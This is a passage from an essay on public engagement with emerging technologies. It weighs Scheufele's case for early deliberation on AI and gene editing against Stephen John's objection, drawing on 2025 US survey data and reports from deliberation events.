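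AI may be the easier subject in one respect, because Americans' views of it do not yet divide neatly by party. In the 2020 survey, 76 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for democratic society. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that political ideology predicts people's views of AI much less well than their views of climate science. *Societal guardrails for AI?* (Eom, Newman and colleagues, 2024), a review of fifteen US surveys, did find the public divided over AI. But people who haven't yet tied their opinion to a party should find it easier to change their minds in a discussion.

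### What "early" can still mean

More than a billion people already use AI, so public engagement on it can no longer be fully upstream. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reported in March that nearly two-thirds of Americans use it at least weekly. It is too late for an early debate about whether the public should have chatbots, and no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

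There is still time to engage the public early on many particular uses of AI. One is the 2023 article's example of hospital beds, since a hospital that has not yet let software allocate them can still ask patients whether it should. Courts, schools, welfare offices and armies are in much the same position. Other decisions have been partly made. Companies have already trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing and pictures, but governments can still set terms for the next models. Only one in four of the researchers in the 2024 survey thought companies should be free to train on anything publicly available.

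One drawback of waiting is that later laws can't undo harm that has already happened, as Bao points out about bans on predictive policing. Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to pass such a ban in June 2020. But advocates of early engagement tend to understate an advantage of waiting, which is that people who use AI every week can argue from experience, whereas most respondents to the 2020 survey knew little about it. Society now knows more about AI but has lost some control over it, which is the trade-off Collingridge described.

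Decisions about data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, come late in the development of the technology but can still be made before construction starts. A town that put a proposed data centre to a vote would give its residents a decision that officials could not simply ignore, which few engagement exercises do. But a ballot offers only a yes or a no, and voters, unlike members of a Danish consensus panel, don't have to hear the other side first. The vote also wouldn't settle what AI should be used for. If a town refuses a data centre to protect its water, its residents will still encounter AI at the hospital, running on computers somewhere else.

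### AI as a threat to the debate

By 2026 Scheufele was also worried about what AI would do to public debate. That July, in the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication*, he said that "bespoke" AI can phrase content to suit each person's preferences in real time. He granted that this could help with emergency messages, but said that commercial or political use would turn an already serious problem of manipulative communication up "to 15 on a 10-point scale". He did not expect markets to fix this, or parents to be able to protect their children from platforms that exploit psychological weaknesses. He concluded that meaningful regulatory intervention "is the only credible path".

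This complicates the 2023 argument that regulation should emerge from public debate. If AI can distort the debate, a society may need some regulation before the debate can work. A government could start with narrow rules, such as requiring chatbots to disclose when someone has paid for them to persuade users, and leave the larger questions about AI's uses to the public. Scheufele does not say whether regulation or debate should come first.

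His warning is also hard to reconcile with his advice. In the same interview, he told science communicators to "frame your message around audience's values, not your own", and gave the example of American conservatives who talk about energy independence instead of climate change. Bespoke AI would do this for one person at a time. The difference must lie in who does it, how openly and for what purpose, and Scheufele seems unsure where to draw the line. In his 2026 slides, he asks the audience where the distinction is, "if there is one", between advocacy and effective science communication.

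Conversations with chatbots can shift people's political opinions, but that alone doesn't show that tailoring makes chatbots more persuasive. Scheufele expects that it does because people respond better to messages that feel written for them. The public is already somewhat wary of AI. In the October 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, 74.4 percent of respondents agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer. That wariness may help people resist false claims, but it helps less against framing, which can rely on true ones.

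In his slides, Scheufele also worries that bespoke AI will sort people more effectively into filter bubbles, where they see mostly what they already like. Unlike persuasion, this sorting can leave people's opinions unchanged, but still give them less to discuss with anyone outside their group. A citizens' panel offers some protection, because random selection brings together people who would otherwise not meet, and they all hear the same briefing. It can't protect the media coverage and everyday conversations that he wanted to improve in 2011, which reach far more people.

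## Whether the public wants a say and whether early deliberation works

Scheufele's case assumes that people want to take part in decisions about new technologies and that they can reach sound judgements about a technology that is still unfamiliar. New evidence from his own group on the first assumption is mixed. The philosopher Stephen John has raised a serious objection to the second.

### What Americans said in 2025

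In September and October 2025, the Wisconsin group ran three online surveys of US adults, with 7,066 respondents in all. There was one each on AI, human gene editing and brain organoids, which are small pieces of human brain tissue that scientists grow in the laboratory and sometimes transplant into mice. Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists*, pooled the answers to the questions common to all three surveys.

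Many of those questions were about "science events", which the report describes as enjoyable, interactive gatherings such as the Wisconsin Science Festival. The table shows the percentage of respondents who at least somewhat agreed that these events should do each of six things.

| Science events should... | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| give me a chance to learn how science works | 89.1 | 93.0 | 86.3 |
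| let me express ethical and societal concerns | 77.7 | 79.1 | 77.9 |
| give the public a say about stopping work that crosses moral boundaries | 51.3 | 44.5 | 60.5 |
| let me try to change scientists' minds about the ethics of their research | 47.7 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| let people like me tell scientists that some research should be off-limits | 38.4 | 32.2 | 46.7 |
| let me try to change how scientists do their research | 35.4 | 31.8 | 39.9 |

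More people agreed than disagreed with every item in the table, though only just in the last two rows, so Mackey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that Americans do not want these events to be a two-way conversation. Someone who tells a scientist about an ethical concern has already started a conversation. A science festival is also an odd place to decide which research to ban. A person could want a citizens' panel with real power over germline editing without wanting to tell a geneticist their views at a festival.

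Support was higher for giving "the public" a say than for letting "people like me" set limits. Some respondents may doubt their own competence more than everyone else's. But the question about the public also specified work that crosses moral boundaries, which people are more likely to want stopped.

Republicans supported setting limits more than Democrats did, but were less convinced that scientists would listen. Overall, 40.8 percent of respondents thought scientists value hearing public views that may change their minds about the ethics of their field. This view was held by 33.1 percent of Republicans and 48.5 percent of Democrats. Organisers who want to hear objections may therefore have the most trouble persuading the people most likely to object to take part.

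Respondents split almost evenly on whether public opinion should play an important role in guiding policy on scientific issues. When they had to choose, 49 percent said it should, and 51 percent said it should not because the issues are too complex for the average person to understand. Only the second answer included a reason, so people who would keep public opinion out for a different reason had no good option. Only 29.4 percent agreed that science should set society's goals, and 34.4 percent agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public, so the result does not show broad support for rule by scientists.

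The gene-editing survey of 2,517 people found similarly mixed views. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing* (Renner, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50.2 percent thought it very or extremely important to involve citizens in the technology's development and uses, while 61.4 percent said the same about involving university scientists and only 20.3 percent about elected officials. Yet 50.6 percent wanted the policy debate to focus more on the science, and 25 percent wanted it to focus more on the public's values. Among Democrats, 62.7 percent favoured the science, compared with 38.4 percent of Republicans, so a call to "stick to the science" may already sound partisan to some of the people it is meant to reassure.

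A preference for science is in some tension with Scheufele's view that the hardest questions about gene editing are about values. But respondents also had strong moral views. In the gene-editing survey, 45.4 percent at least somewhat agreed that editing the germline is wrong regardless of the potential benefits. In the AI survey, Eom and colleagues found that 26.5 percent thought the same about creating AI. About six in ten respondents to each survey expected the technology to cross boundaries that should never be crossed. Evidence of safety can't resolve an objection that holds regardless of the benefits, which supports Scheufele's view that science can't settle the matter.

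Renner and colleagues also asked people to imagine a party at which most of the group disagreed with them about gene editing. On a ten-point scale, 54.5 percent rated their willingness to listen to a different opinion at eight or higher, but only 35.9 percent rated their willingness to voice their own that high. Deliberation needs both, and people probably overstate their willingness to listen.

### Why the figures don't show a trend

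In the 2020 survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents wanted the public to have a say, while in 2025, 49 percent wanted it to have an important role. Differences in the questions could explain the whole gap, so these figures don't show that Americans have lost interest in taking part. The 2020 respondents rated a single statement, whereas the 2025 respondents had to choose between two, one of which included an argument against public influence. The 2025 wording, "an important role", also implies more influence than "a say".

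The 2017 and 2025 results on gene editing are also hard to compare because the questions differed. In 2017, respondents said whether they supported particular uses. The closest question in 2025 was about federal funding for research that involves human gene editing, which 41 percent supported. Someone who would accept an edit that cured their sickle cell disease might still not want the government to pay for the research.

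A fairer comparison is with a November 2024 Pew Research Center survey, from which Mackey and colleagues took the question that split their respondents 49–51. Pew's respondents split 48–51. On another reused question, 41 percent of Pew's respondents thought scientists had too little influence on policy debates, compared with 51.5 percent in Mackey and colleagues' survey. Either opinion changed within a year or the two surveys reached different kinds of people.

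### Framing a message and opening a decision

Mackey and colleagues also asked what people think scientists want from engagement. Large majorities thought scientists want to increase trust in the scientific community (78.6 percent), correct misguided beliefs (77 percent) and move the public closer to viewpoints or behaviours that "follow the science" (70 percent). Only 53.3 percent thought scientists want to engage with people's ethical and societal concerns. Much of the public therefore expects scientists to have the aims of education and acceptance that the 2021 paper criticised.

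Scheufele advises framing messages around the audience's values, but he also wants to open decisions about science to that same audience. Suppose a geneticist convenes a panel on a gene-editing trial for Huntington's disease and introduces the trial as a way to spare children a fatal disease. She could just as accurately have introduced it as a change to the DNA of descendants who can't consent. If she chose the first description because it tends to win support, the panel's approval is partly a result of her framing.

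Scheufele's writings suggest how he would defend himself. He thinks no presentation is neutral, so he wrote in 2011 that an ideal public debate should "offer a wide variety of frames". On this view, the geneticist is adding one way of seeing the trial, and other people should add theirs. In his 2020 slides, he complained that there were too few ways to create engagement "with teeth", and the slides include a statement that policy should draw on public engagement at least as much as on science. Someone who wanted only public acceptance would have little reason to give the public that much influence over policy.

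This is a good defence of a scientist who writes a newspaper column, because readers will also hear from her opponents, but it is much weaker for one who runs the panel and chooses what its members read. Scheufele's advice would be easier to defend if he separated the two roles, as the Danish Board of Technology did by having an expert journalist prepare the briefing.

Even an honest journalist has to leave things out. No briefing, whether it lasted a weekend or a year, could meet Scheufele's 2011 ideal of exposing people to all possible ways of making sense of an issue.

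### John's case for starting with cancer screening

John thinks this need to choose is a reason not to begin public deliberation with CRISPR. He does not name Scheufele in his text or reference list, but he cites the 2017 National Academies report, which Scheufele helped write, as an example of the calls for engagement he disputes.

He begins with a division of labour that he traces to the sociologist Max Weber. Experts can supply the facts that policy needs, but the value judgements should come from the public, because nobody is an expert on how to trade one value against another. Deliberation seems most useful where these trade-offs are hard, and people usually take public controversy as a sign that they are. So they want the public to discuss CRISPR, but leave doctors to decide about the Apgar score, a quick check of a newborn's health.

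John's first objection is that controversy is a poor guide to difficulty. Cancer screening, for example, is popular, and in one survey three in four British adults wanted more of it. Yet screening leads some people to have treatment, even a mastectomy, for a growth that would never have made them ill. Nobody can tell afterwards who they were, so people harmed by screening may be grateful for it. Screening also causes anxiety, depends on statistics that patients struggle to understand, and may widen health inequalities because some social classes take it up more than others.

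His second objection is that deliberation can't separate facts from values. If the public settles the values first and asks for a screening programme that avoids unnecessary anxiety, experts still end up deciding whether that means screening for breast cancer every two years or every three.

Experts usually explain the facts before a panel deliberates. But researchers with limited money may have to choose between studying overtreatment and counting the lives that screening saves. A short briefing may have room for figures on anxiety or on uptake among ethnic minorities, but not both. Good scientific practice permits either choice. If the experts leave out inequality, the panel will probably not raise it, even if its members would have cared about it a great deal. John calls this a misalignment between the values implicit in the experts' work and the values the public would endorse after full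 deliberation. It can happen without anyone being dishonest or noticing it.

For screening, John's preferred remedy is a proposal by the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk in which members of the public hear rival experts argue for different policies, somewhat as in a court case. He expects this to backfire for CRISPR, because evidence about long-term effects is missing, companies hope to make a great deal of money, and people may already have tied their opinions to their politics. A contest between experts could then push people to side with whoever seems to share their politics.

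John therefore wants the public to deliberate about mundane medicine and experts to decide about controversial technologies in private. A few laypeople from the public deliberations could attend the experts' meetings and report the reasons people gave and what they agreed on. Bioethicists or social scientists could do this instead. John admits that this conclusion is too neat and that political legitimacy may still require public engagement on some controversial subjects.

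### How well the objection fits the evidence

Breuer and Penkler (2024), in *Between Open Deliberation and the Capturing of Public Opinion*, observed three events on genome editing in German cities. Each lasted ninety minutes and drew 40 to 80 people, who had chosen to come. Two experts gave short talks, and participants then answered yes-or-no questions by sitting on one side of the room or the other. John criticises this facts-first order. A moderator told the audience that a gut opinion was worth as much as a well-informed one.

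The participants examined the questions more critically than the format required. When the organisers asked whether it was right to offer gene therapy to patients with HIV, one participant asked whether they meant somatic or germline therapy, because the answer depended on it. When they asked about fighting malaria with genetically modified mosquitoes, one person said yes on the understanding that nothing bad would happen, and another said no because the risks were unsettled. Ordinary people can evidently find hidden assumptions in a question about a new technology, but it is much harder for them to notice when a study has not been done.

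The organisers first promised to pass the results to politicians and scientists but later played down that aim, and their report summarised the discussions in a single page. Some participants wanted the results to have more political influence, which better deliberation would not have given them.

Scheufele's own 2011 paper gives some support to John's worry about controversy. It cites research in which discussing controversial science drove groups of laypeople further apart. It also describes how the US Department of Homeland Security used community acceptance as one criterion when choosing a site for a biodefence laboratory. The department's ratings tended to follow visible opposition. In the communities it marked down, people thought local opinion was overwhelmingly negative, but actual support was significantly higher. Feeney (2025), in *Polarizing Biotechnologies and a Polarized Public*,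 likewise argues that some forms of engagement on genome editing could worsen polarisation. He sees more promise in stronger forms of deliberation, but thinks the barriers to them may be insurmountable for now.

Closed deliberation, however, doesn't remove misalignments, and it excludes many of the people who might notice them. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference narrowed the questions to the risks they knew best, a complaint that resembles John's about briefings. They conclude that CRISPR needs wider deliberation. John replies to such worries that professional norms make it easier to shield experts from commercial pressure than the public. That is plausible for a national screening committee, but less plausible for a field whose leading researchers own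 shares in companies that use the technology.

Organisers can recruit a broader group than the German events did. CSPO (2022), a science policy centre at Arizona State University, describes four US forums on human genome editing, held in Boston, Phoenix, Waco and online, whose participants were demographically diverse and received information beforehand. A mixed group is more likely to include someone who asks about a missing subject, but it may not include anyone who has studied it.

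### What it means if early frames stick

Scheufele's claim that early frames are hard to change helps both sides. If he is right, companies and campaigners will teach everyone how to think about CRISPR while citizens practise deliberating about cancer screening, and the effect will be hard to undo. John inadvertently gives a reason to start before misinformation arrives when he says that older controversies, such as the one over the MMR vaccine, are hard to deliberate about because people have already absorbed so much misleading information.

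But the first panels on a technology depend on a few experts and very little evidence, so if early frames last, one that leaves out something important could shape the debate for years. Lasting frames increase both the benefit of early deliberation that goes well and the harm if it goes badly. If frames are easier to change than Scheufele thinks, waiting and starting badly would both do less harm.

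*What we know about effective public engagement on CRISPR and beyond* allows a reply to John, though it appeared five years before his article. He counts something as engagement only if it gives the public real input into policy decisions or control over them. The 2021 paper lists a wider range of goals, including responsible innovation, in which affected people continuously advise researchers. Huntington's families who joined a project at the start could, for example, ask for a study of how children feel about having an edited genome, years before anyone wrote a briefing. This addresses the misalignment where it begins. John grants that scientists might try to match their research to what the public cares about, but warns that they could reinforce prejudices, such as an exaggerated fear of cancer compared with other diseases. Affected families have blind spots too, and there is still no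 good evidence that this kind of collaboration works.

In the 2025 gene-editing survey, nearly half of the respondents thought it wrong to edit the germline whatever the benefits, which is a problem for John's alternative. Few people object to a mammogram on such grounds, so a panel on screening would never hear the objection, and its members could not report it to a closed meeting on CRISPR. They could tell that meeting a lot about how people weigh harm, consent and fairness, but very little about whether humanity should have the power to edit the germline at all. People can discuss that question reasonably well without the long-term data that John worries is missing.

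John doesn't discuss AI, but parts of his argument apply to it. His concern about money applies at least as strongly, since private companies control so much of the research. His concern about political identity applies less for now. In the 2025 surveys, Democrats were about 25 percentage points more likely than Republicans to support federal funding for gene-editing research, but only about 10 points more likely to support it for AI research. Many uses of AI are also mundane in his sense. A hospital that wants software to rank patients on its waiting list faces much the same questions about harm and fairness as a screening programme, so John and Scheufele could agree on cases like this.
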